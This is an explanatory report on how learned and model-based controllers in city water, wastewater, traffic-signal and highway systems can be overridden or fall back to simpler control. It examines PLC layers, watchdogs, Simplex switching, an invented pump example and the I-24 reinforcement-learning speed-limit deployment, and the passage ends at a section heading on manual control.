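# Safe shutdown and human override for learned controllers in city traffic, water and power systems

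## How city control systems are built and what override means in them

Cities run their water supply, sewers, traffic signals and electricity with operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment such as pumps, signals and breakers. Most of it follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as starting a pump when the tank falls to a set level or holding a light green for a set number of seconds. Some utilities and road agencies now add a learned controller, whose decision rule comes from data or simulated experience, or a model-based controller, which picks actions by predicting their effects with an explicit model of the system. Both kinds can save energy, chemicals or travel time, but they can also fail in ways that hand-written rules do not. When that happens, a person or another system has to take over while service continues.

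How hard it is to override a learned controller depends largely on which computer it runs on, what sits between it and the equipment, and what the equipment does when the controller's messages stop. Most of this design predates learned controllers. Engineers created it to handle operator mistakes and dropped radio links.

### From the control room to the pump

An operator starts a drinking-water pump in Seattle by clicking "start" on a screen in the control centre. The screen belongs to the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software through which operators monitor and command many sites. SCADA sends the command by landline or radio to the pump station's programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged local computer that runs fixed control logic. Seattle Public Utilities' design standard, *Chapter 10 I&C (SCADA)* (2021), describes the next steps. The PLC checks the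 position of a switch at the pump. If the switch is set to "remote", the PLC sends a start signal to the motor's control gear. If it is set to "local" or "off", the PLC sends nothing, despite the operator's command. Once the motor runs, a contact in its starter closes, sending a signal back through the PLC to the operator's screen.

The PLC usually runs a control loop without operator input. The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such loops. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. Loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes. The control centre works more slowly. In one of NIST's examples, it collects readings every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints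 as needed.

At a municipal well in Ontario, the PLC sets the chlorine pump's rate from the well's flow and a target dose (Nasby, 2020). With an illustrative flow of 20 litres a second and a target of 2 milligrams per litre, the PLC would add 40 milligrams of chlorine a second. If the flow doubled, the PLC would double the feed automatically, so a person or learned controller would only have to choose the target dose.

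This arrangement also lets a station keep running when it loses its link to the control room, because a PLC with a setpoint and a working sensor can continue to control the equipment. Some equipment never had a link. In Seattle's water distribution system, SCADA monitors and controls only three of the 65 pressure-regulating valve stations.

### Where a learned controller sits

Engineers often describe these layers with the Purdue model, which stacks a utility's devices and networks in numbered levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives examples of AI for each level.

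| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and finding deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
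| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives, systems that manage a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office networks | Improving workflows, often with language models; analysing exported data |

Few of these entries are controllers. The models at levels 2 and 3 warn and advise, and a person acts. A learned controller that changes setpoints on its own usually runs at the same levels, on a server above the PLC. It reads measurements from SCADA and sends setpoints to the PLC along the same path as an operator's commands, and the PLC handles both in the same way. This makes the learned controller easier to remove, because the PLC can ignore its setpoints and the control loop below will keep working.

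Seqwater, Queensland's bulk water supplier, made a similar division a design rule in the control standard it approved in May 2026. A supervisory controller gives equipment permission to operate, but control stays at the lowest level. Interlocks, the rules that block or stop an action under a stated condition, should preferably stay there too. A pump with permission to run is still subject to its own protection.

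Some other placements are harder to back out of. Engineers can put the learned rule inside the PLC and let it compute the motor speed or valve position directly. That avoids network delays, but it can also displace the old loop, leaving nothing to return to unless someone has kept the old logic alongside. A distant server could also command the actuators itself, in which case every lost message matters. Overriding a purely advisory system takes no equipment, because an operator chooses whether to type in its suggestions.

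### How these controllers choose, and whether they keep changing

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, mostly in simulation. At each step the controller receives the state, such as tank levels or queue lengths, and picks an action, such as a setpoint. It then receives a reward, a number engineers have designed to score the result. For a pump, the reward might be the negative of the electricity bill, minus a penalty for low pressure. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is often a neural network, and engineers can tell little from its weights about what it will do in a state that training never covered. If the engineers left something out of the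 reward, training does not adjust the policy to protect it.

Model predictive control, the most common model-based method, makes a new plan at every step. The controller starts from the latest measurements and uses its model to predict the effects of a sequence of future actions, say over the next 24 hours. It searches for the sequence that best meets its objective over that period while staying within stated limits, such as a minimum tank level. Then it applies only the first action, measures again and repeats the search. An engineer can read the limits directly, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the limits protect the tank only to the extent that the model predicts correctly. The search also sometimes runs out of time or finds no sequence that satisfies every limit, so the controller needs a rule for what to do at those steps.

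Some controllers keep changing after installation, and others don't. A frozen policy changes only when its makers issue a new release. Its outputs still vary with the state, but the rule behind them stays the same, so engineers can test the same rule that will run. A controller with online adaptation changes its own rule using data it gathers in service. The National Alliance for Water Innovation's *Foundational Control Methods For Water Treatment Systems* describes a pilot desalination unit at the Colorado School of Mines that worked this way. Researchers had the software build its model from sensor data and keep updating it. When the salinity of the incoming water changed, the controller found a new operating optimum without an operator's help, even though no sensor measured the change. The brief gives no figure for the improvement, and one pilot unit is much smaller than a city's supply,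 but the example shows why adaptation is attractive. The drawback is that the controller an operator switches back on may no longer be the one that engineers tested, and it can also learn from the interruptions.

### Override, interruption and shutdown

Switching off a learned controller can mean an override, an interruption or a shutdown. An override replaces the controller's output with one chosen by a person or a fixed rule, while the service keeps running. For example, an operator sets a pump's speed to 60% and the pump runs at that speed. An interruption takes the controller out of the loop for a time, after which it may resume. A shutdown stops the controller, or the equipment it drives, until someone restarts it. Customers may not notice if an optimiser on a server is shut down, but shutting down the pump may leave a district without water.

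A machine's safe state is the condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. For many machines, such as a bench saw, that state is standstill. City services can seldom be made safe by stopping them, because sewage keeps arriving at a station whose pumps have stopped and cars keep arriving at a junction whose signals have gone dark. *Standard Control and Functionality Specification* (Toulson, 2007), written for Winnipeg's water treatment plant, requires the equipment to revert to a safe state if a wire breaks or any PLC fails, and defines "safe" as "no danger to personnel". A stopped pump meets that definition, which doesn't cover the households' need for water.

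City systems that use learned controllers need a fallback controller, a simpler automatic control that takes over when the learned one fails or is no longer in the control loop, and human operators as a further backup. NIST recommends that operational technology (OT) systems degrade in steps, from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation in which operators do more, to manual operation with no automation. CISA also wants AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

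Stopping the equipment is still sometimes right. Seattle Public Utilities has the PLC shut down a station's pumps when the pressure on their inlet side falls too low. For excessive outlet pressure, its standard allows an alarm, a stop in PLC logic or a hardwired interlock. Engineers call a trip of this kind a safety function if it is meant to prevent a specified hazard and works separately from ordinary control. The standard IEC 61508 grades how reliably a safety function must work. These trips should stay active when an operator takes over from a learned controller. An emergency shutdown does not always switch equipment off. On Winnipeg's motorised valves, the command overrides both local and remote control and drives the valve to a predetermined position, which engineers have to choose for each valve.

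### The parts that make a takeover possible

The oldest of these parts is the hand/off/auto switch, which Seattle Public Utilities requires for every wastewater pump. In "hand" a person on site runs the pump, in "off" the pump does not run, and in "auto" the PLC may start it. Some of Seattle's valves have two similar switches, one inside the underground vault and one outside. The person closest to the moving parts has priority, because the inner switch can lock out the outer one, and the outer one can lock out both the PLC and the control room.

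An operator across town can't easily reach a switch in a vault, so Toulson also provides a "remote manual" mode, in which the operator sets the pump speed from a screen. None of these modes separates an optimiser from the PLC's own automation, because "Auto" covers both. A utility that installs a learned controller needs another selector so that an operator can disconnect the optimiser and keep the automatic control beneath it. Without that selector, the only way to overrule a bad setpoint may be to run the pump manually.

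Control systems can also limit setpoints. In Winnipeg, engineers set a minimum and maximum speed for each variable-speed drive, operators choose a speed, and an alarm reports any value outside the range. If the PLC also clips or rejects such values, it acts as a safety guard, a fixed rule between a learned controller and the equipment that corrects or blocks disallowed outputs. Such a guard can't catch a value that is within the range but wrong for the current conditions.

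Measurements also need checking. The Winnipeg instruments send their readings as an electric current, and the PLC flags a reading as out of range if the current stays below 3.5 or above 20.5 milliamperes for a set time. Depending on the application, the PLC then freezes the value that the control logic uses or sets it to zero or 100%. Engineers chose these substitutes with fixed logic in mind. A learned controller that receives the frozen value without the alarm cannot distinguish a broken level sensor from a tank whose level is steady.

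A watchdog detects when a controller has stopped sending anything. A working device keeps changing a signal, called its heartbeat, and a timer elsewhere raises an alarm if the changes stop. The City of Tulsa's *Communication Fail Add-On Instruction* (2024) describes a simple version for links between PLCs, with a default delay of 60 seconds. The operator's alarm stays off until someone enables it. The block has no outputs to equipment, so engineers must write separate logic to put another controller in charge. They must also take the heartbeat from the program that computes the setpoints, because a background process on the same server can keep sending one long after that program has hung.

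If a pump is running at 55% speed and the fallback controller's formula gives 80%, an abrupt switch can send a pressure surge down the pipe. The usual fallback is a proportional-integral controller, whose output is K·e + I, where e is the current error, K is a fixed multiplier, and I is a running total built up from past errors. At the moment of transfer, the software sets I to the current output minus K·e, so that the fallback's first output equals the old one and then changes gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and Toulson lists it among the functions of Winnipeg's control loops.

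Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, generalized this arrangement in 2001 with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. The obvious alternative is to build several different complex versions that check each other. Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's paper, that dividing the development effort this way can raise or lower reliability; the key is a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions.

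The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The complex controller may run only while the system is in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. For a tank, this means the water must be low enough that the simple controller could take over and speed up the pump before the tank overflowed. The guarantee depends on the engineers knowing how fast the tank can fill and how fast the pump can respond. It also depends on the switch working, which is a reason to keep the switch as simple as the simple controller itself.

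### A pump whose optimiser stops responding

In this invented example, a wastewater station has one variable-speed pump. Sewage collects in a wet well, a chamber with a surface area of 20 square metres that overflows if the level rises 1.5 metres above target. Every minute, an optimiser on a server sends the PLC a new pump speed, chosen to use electricity when it is cheap. The PLC accepts any speed from 30% to 95%. At 2 a.m. the pump runs at 55% and removes 50 litres a second, matching the inflow.

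At **02:00** the optimiser hangs, and in the same minute a storm raises the inflow to 80 litres a second. The PLC still holds the last speed it received, 55%, which is well within the limits, so the guard does nothing. The well gains 30 litres a second, which raises its level by 9 centimetres a minute. If nothing else happened, it would overflow in just under 17 minutes.

At **02:01** the heartbeat has not changed for 60 seconds. The watchdog raises its alarm, and the PLC's added logic stops accepting speeds from the server and selects the fallback, a proportional-integral controller that holds the level. The water is 9 centimetres too high, with about 1.4 metres of room left. K is one percentage point of speed per centimetre, so K·e is 9, and the software sets I to 46 so that the pump stays at 55%. Every further centimetre adds a percentage point of speed, and I grows as well, until the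 pump keeps up with the storm.

If the heartbeat had continued, the guard and the watchdog would both have missed the fault, but a Simplex-style test on the level itself would have caught it. With the switching line half a metre above target, the fallback would have taken over after five and a half minutes, with a metre to spare. A smooth start would then be the wrong choice, and engineers might well have the pump go straight to full speed.

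At 02:10, the duty operator reads the alarm. The fallback is working, so it may be best to leave it alone. The operator could also override it by setting the pump speed themselves, or send someone to turn the switch to "hand". If the level sensor failed as well, a station built to Seattle's standard would disable its automatic level control and run the pumps from float switches, which are crude but need neither the sensor nor the server.

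At 02:40 the server restarts and the heartbeat returns. The rule for what happens next has to be set beforehand. One option is to return control to the optimiser automatically once the heartbeat has stayed healthy for a preset time, which is how Winnipeg's out-of-range alarms clear. This would spare the operator a task after every brief network fault, but it would also repeatedly return control of the pump to a server that hangs every half hour. The alternative is to keep the optimiser out until a person readmits it. Under either rule, the optimiser has to load the present level and pump speed before it sends its first setpoint, because the last values it holds date from before the storm.

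## Speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

Since 8 March 2024, a reinforcement-learning policy has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, which runs southeast from Nashville. The Tennessee Department of Transportation, not a city, runs the road, but this report includes the system because its builders have published an unusual amount about how the policy fits into a working control room, including how often fixed rules correct its choices.

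The road has eight to ten lanes and carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Gantries cross it about every half mile, 34 westbound (towards Nashville) and 33 eastbound. Each shows one speed limit for all lanes, and the limit can change every 30 seconds. The signs mainly warn drivers of queues ahead. A driver who reaches the tail of a queue may be going 50 mph faster than the traffic in front, and lower limits before the queue give that driver time to slow down.

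### What the policy sees and how it learned

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Control System*. Most of them work at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, which developed the system with the Southwest Research Institute. Each gantry has its own agent, but all 67 agents run the same neural network with the same weights, so they behave differently only because they receive different inputs.

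Each agent receives five numbers and picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Two of the numbers are the traffic speed and the occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at the agent's own radar unit, which is usually a little downstream of the gantry. Two more are the same readings for the next gantry upstream. All four readings are averages over 90 seconds, and the agent gets no data on traffic further away. The fifth number is the limit selected for the next gantry downstream. Because each agent needs this limit, the software works upstream, starting with the last gantry that drivers reach.

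The training reward was a weighted sum of three terms. One penalised high limits in congestion, another rewarded a smooth series of reductions before the tail of a queue, and the third rewarded high limits when traffic allowed them. The team trained eight agents entirely in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile westbound stretch with one busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first simulated hour, and the inflow halved in the second so that the queue could clear. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though those drivers also slow the ones behind them.

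The researchers then tried the policy in a simulation of the full 17 miles westbound, with 34 agents and several bottlenecks. They do not describe a similar simulation of the eastbound side. From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran on live sensor data without controlling the signs, which let engineers see its choices on the real road.

By this account, the policy produced in the simulator is frozen. That is harder to reconcile with the state's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), which describes the wider decision-support system, including the speed-limit policy, as "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs". The phrase may refer to other functions. Slides from I-24 MOTION (2023), the corridor's traffic-monitoring project, show the system suggesting corridor plans for operators to approve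 and learning from their edits. Neither document describes any way for the speed-limit policy to update itself.

### From the policy's choice to the sign

The software applies four corrections before a gantry displays the network's chosen limit. The first enforces a rule in the US manual on traffic signs that limits in a slowdown may drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next. The reward encourages small drops but can't guarantee them, so the software uses invalid action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the network's options before it chooses. If the next gantry downstream is set to show d, every limit above d + 10 is invalid. For example, if the downstream limit is 50, the network can choose 30, 40, 50 or 60 for the upstream gantry, but not 70.

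Masking makes the network choose from only the permitted speed limits, whereas trimming changes a forbidden choice to the nearest permitted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network assigns probabilities of 5%, 30%, 5%, 10% and 50% to limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, and that 70 is forbidden. Trimming would replace 70, the most probable limit, with 60. Masking sets the probability of 70 to zero and rescales the rest to 10%, 60%, 10% and 20%, so 40 becomes the most probable. Masking works only for rules that engineers can turn into a list of forbidden actions before each choice.

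The rule applies only when limits fall from one gantry to the next. Once drivers have passed a queue, the limit can rise from 30 to 70 mph in one step. Before the queue, if a sign shows 30 mph, the three gantries leading up to it can show at most 60, 50 and 40 mph. The gantries are half a mile apart, so drivers see a reduced limit at least a mile and a half before they reach the 30 mph sign.

The second correction, speed matching, keeps the signs close to the actual speed of traffic, as the traffic management centre requires. Let f(v) be the measured speed v rounded up to the next multiple of 10. The software then applies these rules, keeping the result between 30 and 70:

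- If the agent picks 30, the limit becomes the smaller of d + 10 and f(v).
- If the agent picks 70 and occupancy is at or above a threshold, the limit becomes f(v).
- Otherwise the agent's choice stands.

For example, if an agent picks 30 mph while traffic moves at 43 mph and the next sign downstream is at 30, f(v) is 50 and d + 10 is 40, so the limit becomes 40. If an agent picks 70 in dense traffic moving at 38 mph, the limit also becomes 40. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass through unchanged, because Zhang and colleagues expected large mismatches mainly at the two extremes. The guard would therefore allow a limit of 60 over traffic moving at 20 mph.

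Once every gantry in one direction has a provisional limit V, the third correction caps each limit at the local maximum Vmax, so V′ = min(V, Vmax). The maximum is 70 mph on most of the route, but 65 or 55 mph on some segments.

The fourth removes single-gantry bounces, in which one sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. The middle value becomes the larger of its two neighbours: V″ = max(V′ upstream, V′ downstream). In the direction of travel, 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. In the first paper on the deployment, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) printed this formula with a minimum, which would give 30, 30, 50. Either version removes the bounce, but the minimum gives drivers a lower limit. The team has released the deployed code, so readers can check which version it uses.

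Bounce removal has to come after the local maximum is applied, because maximums can create bounces. If two gantries have a maximum of 50 mph and the one between them shows 70, bounce removal lowers the middle sign to 50. However, no later step in the published chain checks the 10 mph rule again. An agent upstream may have chosen 70 because its neighbour also intended 70, before the maximum cut the neighbour to 50. Drivers would then see a 20 mph drop. The manual's rule concerns slowdowns in traffic, so it may not cover a fixed local limit, and the traffic centre's own software may catch such drops.

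### What operators can change

That software, SmartWay CS, receives the finished limits, checks that they break no constraint and posts them to the gantries. Zhang and colleagues don't say what it does with a limit that fails this check. No person approves each limit, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because the 67 gantries each need a decision every 30 seconds, or 134 a minute in total. Operators do approve slower decisions, such as plans for diverting traffic.

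Operators also log incidents in SmartWay CS and can set a custom maximum for a gantry, for example during roadworks. This maximum is the only documented way for them to override the policy, and it can force a lower limit but not a higher one. If the software accepts a maximum of 30, that sign will show 30 whatever the agent picks, because no agent can go lower. When a sign shows 30 above fast, free-flowing traffic, raising the maximum does not change the sign, and the published accounts describe no other command for raising the limit.

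Engineers can also control the system by releasing new versions, though this is slower. They use five environments. The development and testing environments and a mirror of the live system are at Vanderbilt, while the demonstration and live environments are at the state transport department. A new version first runs for about a month on live traffic data without controlling the signs. The team then connects it to SmartWay CS and works through a checklist of expected responses before the department installs it. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process. It tests planned changes thoroughly, but it is too slow to help when a policy goes wrong in live use.

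Neither the Vanderbilt papers nor Castro and Barbour describe an off switch, who may use one, or what the signs show if the connection to SmartWay CS drops. The state's evaluators wanted a period without the system to gather comparison data, but switching it off for that purpose "was not an option" because the department did not want to deprive drivers of the possible benefits. The evaluation therefore includes no planned interruption from which others could learn, though this doesn't mean that operators are unable to stop the controller.

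The obvious fallback is the rule-based algorithm that set the limits before March 2024 by following the measured traffic speed. In June 2024 it was still running on live data alongside the policy, without controlling the signs, but switching to it is not part of any published procedure. Every sign could instead return to its ordinary maximum. Drivers would lose the warnings, but the road would work much as it did before the signs went live in June 2023, which is a milder outcome than a stopped sewage pump. Holding the last limits could be worse, because a 30 mph limit left over from the rush hour might lead some drivers to brake on an empty road while others carried on at 70.

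### How often the guards step in

Vanderbilt says the policy operates "up to 98% of the time", with the guards overriding it for the rest. *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an anniversary notice from the research network CPS-VO, describes this as "98% effectiveness". The figure comes from about 34 million decisions between March and September 2024, and it excludes the gantries with lower local maximum speeds. With every gantry included, the policy's output was not overridden 81.3% of the time westbound and 87.4% eastbound.

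| Gantries and hours | Policy's output stood | Speed matching | Local maximum | Bounce removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All, westbound, peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| All, eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All, eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum only, westbound, whole day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
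| 70 mph maximum only, westbound, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum only, eastbound, whole day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 70 mph maximum only, eastbound, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% |

It is fair to separate those gantries because all the agents share one policy, which learned on a road where 70 mph was always allowed. On a 55 mph segment in light traffic, the policy keeps picking 70 and the guard keeps correcting it. This mismatch is known, and it is little evidence of how well the policy judges traffic. Zhang and colleagues put six such gantries in each direction, while the 2024 paper has six westbound and four eastbound. The correction rates fit the 2024 count better. Six gantries are 18% of the westbound total, and the maximum speed limit corrected 16% of westbound decisions. If the eastbound side also had six, its 9.6% rate would mean that the correction was idle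 nearly half the time at those gantries.

The 98% is also an average over the whole day, including long quiet periods when 70 mph is the right limit and almost any policy would choose it. At peak times, when the signs matter most, the guards changed 13.5% of eastbound decisions even on the 70 mph gantries. The counts also treat the masked policy as the policy, so a decision is counted as unchanged even if masking ruled out the speed the network ranked highest. How often that happens is not public.

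The guards are meant to catch such outputs, so their use is not a sign of failure. But the 98% figure measures how often the policy's output complied with four fixed rules. Showing that the speed limits were useful to drivers would require different evidence.

### Do the signs warn drivers in time?

The researchers used 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along a 4.2-mile stretch of the interstate. They simulated vehicles driving through the speeds recorded on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, and compared the traffic each vehicle would have met with the limits the signs displayed. The comparison covered seven westbound gantries. Whenever a simulated vehicle dropped below 30 mph between two gantries, the gantry before the slowdown should have shown 30 mph. It did so in 88.6% of cases under the learned controller, against 74.4% under the rule-based algorithm running alongside it. When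 a sign did show 30 mph, the warning was false 1.6% of the time for the learned controller and 1.7% for the rule-based algorithm. This is the best evidence for the learned controller, because both algorithms faced the same traffic.

The policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. It took less than a minute on average, against 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm, while reports reached the traffic centre's database after more than nine minutes. The researchers marked the start of each event by hand on maps of the same radar data that the policy uses. A slowdown that began between two sensors would appear late in that data, so the true delays may be longer than those measured. This problem affects the comparison between the two algorithms less than it affects the absolute delays.

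Some staff at the centre now treat a sudden drop in the posted speed limits as an alarm and turn a camera to the spot. An operator on the morning shift told the state's evaluators that the centre often sees crashes this way before the police receive a call. If operators switch the policy off, they also lose this alarm, unless the fallback sets the limits on the signs too.

### What happened to crashes

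The summary of the March 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a 26% fall in the crash rate. The state's final report gives 14%. Both documents contain the same monthly counts, so these are two readings of one analysis:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active (limit below the maximum) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive (limit at the maximum) | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
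| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper does not show how it calculated the 26%. It most likely adds the 14% fall to the 12% rise, using crashes at inactive signs to estimate what would have happened anyway, but nobody involved has confirmed this. Even on that reasoning, dividing one ratio by the other gives a fall of about 24%. The 14% is the figure to use because the table supports it directly.

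The before-and-after comparison is a weak basis for judging the learned policy. The "after" year runs from 20 June 2023 to 19 June 2024, and the policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of it. Adding the first two rows gives 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after, so the total did not fall. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so the rate per vehicle fell by about 5%. The 14% drop is from roughly 221 crashes to 190. If crashes occurred independently at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one pair of years in eight.

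The split between active and inactive periods adds another uncertainty. There were no variable signs in the "before" year, so the researchers estimated when they would have been active by running old radar data through the algorithm. An error in that estimate would move crashes from one row to the other and change both percentages. In a separate evaluation for the state, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) found the same radar data too limited to represent traffic before the signs, and used speed data from an outside supplier instead.

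Castro and Barbour also compare each phase of the project with the average for the same dates in earlier years, using police-reported crashes:

| Phase | Primary crashes | Rear-end collisions | Serious-injury crashes | Estimated crash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, before the decision-support system (June–September 2023) | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 | 6 to 4 | −30% |
| Rule-based system (September 2023–February 2024) | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 | 14 to 17 | −18% |
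| Learned policy (March–December 2024) | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 | 27 to 30 | +14% |

Crashes fell by 245 under the learned policy, which is encouraging, especially as rear-end collisions, the type the signs should prevent, fell by 23%. But the first phase had a slightly larger percentage fall without the policy, so the algorithm can't be the only cause. The $32 million rise in estimated cost is also puzzling. The state attributes it mainly to serious injuries, but three more such crashes, at the state's own value of about $1.25 million each, would add less than $4 million.

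A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the speed-limit signs from that of other changes between the two periods. Overhead lane-closure signs were introduced at the same time, and some of the baseline comes from 2021, when travel was still recovering from the pandemic. Neighbouring motorways provide a partial check: in the "after" year, crashes rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 south of Nashville and 9% on Interstate 40 to the east, where traffic also grew. The flat crash total on Interstate 24 looks better against those increases, provided crashes on all three roads would otherwise have followed the same trend.

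The crash records are incomplete as well. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database held 56% of the crashes that the roadside cameras detected, and the police-based database held 45%. The centre also logged a larger share of the crashes that occurred once the signs were in place, so the monthly counts may understate the system's benefit.

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, found more modest results for the signs as a whole. Rear-end crashes fell by 14.0%, and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, fell by 13.8% instead of 50%. Peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to cautious speed limit settings. They estimate a return of $1.13 for every dollar spent on the whole corridor project, compared with $4.98 in the state's report. Part of the gap arises because the state counts 15 years of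 benefits at a 3.1% discount rate, while Gu and Han count 10 years at 7%. The state also estimates annual crash savings of $29.8 million, compared with their $10.1 million, and $13.2 million of the state's figure is the value of a single avoided death.

### Sensors before software

The project team developed its algorithms in a simulator partly because construction ran late. It had planned to use data from the new roadside equipment, but supply problems delayed the equipment until June 2023. Castro and Barbour recommend waiting until field devices are complete and their data validated before starting to develop a model, or borrowing data from equipment already in service. The U.S. Department of Transportation published the same lesson for other road agencies in *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026).

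When the researchers in the camera study gave the unchanged policy speeds from the cameras instead of the radar, its rate of correct warnings rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. Judging the ordinary system by the radar alone would have hidden the problem, because it scored 98.0% by that measure.

A sensor fault can affect the guards too, since speed matching uses the same radar data as the policy. Suppose a faulty radar unit reports 65 mph and low occupancy while the traffic below it crawls. The policy would choose 70 mph, and speed matching would not change it. Masking would still lower the limit if the next gantry downstream had working sensors and showed 50 mph or less. Otherwise the sign would stay at 70 mph until someone at the traffic centre noticed the queue on a camera and set a lower maximum.

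## Traffic signals at city intersections

Two conflicting green lights can send drivers into each other at full speed, whereas drivers shown a wrong speed limit on Interstate 24 can still see the traffic ahead and brake. Traffic engineers therefore don't leave a junction's lights to a single computer, and the protections they built for ordinary signal timers also apply to a learned controller.

Most of these protections are in a metal cabinet beside the junction. Inside it, a controller unit, which does the job of a PLC, sets which phase gets a green light and for how long. A phase is one movement, or several that can go at the same time. Load switches turn the unit's outputs into power for the lamps. A learned controller can run in the control centre or on a second computer in the cabinet. In both cases it sends requests to the controller unit, which can reject them.

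### Limits inside the controller unit

*NTCIP 1202 v04* (AASHTO / ITE / NEMA, 2025), a draft US standard for communicating with signal controllers, defines several of these requests. "Hold" keeps the present green, and its definition contains no time limit. "Phase omit" skips a phase. "Force off" ends a green, but only if traffic is waiting on a conflicting phase. It has no effect during the first part of the green, the walk signal or the time allowed for pedestrians to finish crossing, so a learned controller that changes its decision every second can't strand someone halfway across the road.

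Local engineers choose the minimum green and yellow times. ITE's *Requirements Traceability Matrix (RTM)* (2024), an earlier draft of the same standard's requirements, requires the unit to accept a minimum green from 0 to 255 seconds and a yellow from 0 to 25.5 seconds. A minimum green set to zero provides no protection.

The rules for yellow lights are tighter. They come from the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, whose 11th edition became the national standard in January 2024 through a rule in the Federal Register (2023). States publish their own versions. Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), the chapter for California, recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and prohibits varying it from cycle to cycle within the same timing plan. A red clearance interval often follows the yellow, during which cross traffic still waits so that the last cars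 can leave. The signal may lengthen this interval for one cycle if a detector predicts that a driver will run the red light, but may not shorten it.

A learned controller that obeys the manual can choose when a green ends, but it can't shorten the yellow to gain capacity. The FHWA, the US federal highway agency, credits well-timed yellows with cutting red-light running by 36–50% and total crashes by 8–14%, so letting an optimiser adjust them puts a large safety benefit at risk.

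### The conflict monitor and flashing lights

The conflict monitor is a separate device, which the newer standards call a malfunction management unit. It is wired to the green, yellow and red outputs of each load switch, so it checks the power going to the lamps, not the computers' commands. This matters because a failed load switch can light a green that no computer commanded. If the monitor detects conflicting greens, it switches the junction from normal operation to flashing lights. In the terms used earlier, this is a safety function, while the limits in the controller unit are safety guards.

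Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal to have a monitor circuit, a manual switch to start flashing operation, and an independent flasher. The flashing must continue even if someone removes the controller unit, the monitor or both, so a technician can take out a faulty controller while the lights still warn drivers. A scheduled change to flashing must wait for a suitable point in the cycle and can't go from green to red without a yellow. The monitor may also start the flashing at any moment, so in an emergency drivers may not get a yellow.

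In Wisconsin, according to WisDOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, flashing yellow lets drivers enter with caution, while flashing red requires them to stop and then proceed as at a stop sign. Signals in ordinary flashing operation often show yellow to the main road and red to the side roads. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red in every direction after a fault. All-red flashing is more cautious, but every car has to stop, so a busy intersection can handle far fewer cars.

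Flashing mode prevents conflicting greens but handles rush-hour city traffic poorly. In California, signals must return to normal operation at the start of the main road's green. After all-red flashing, every direction should first show a steady red for at least six seconds.

### Manual control and the stored plan

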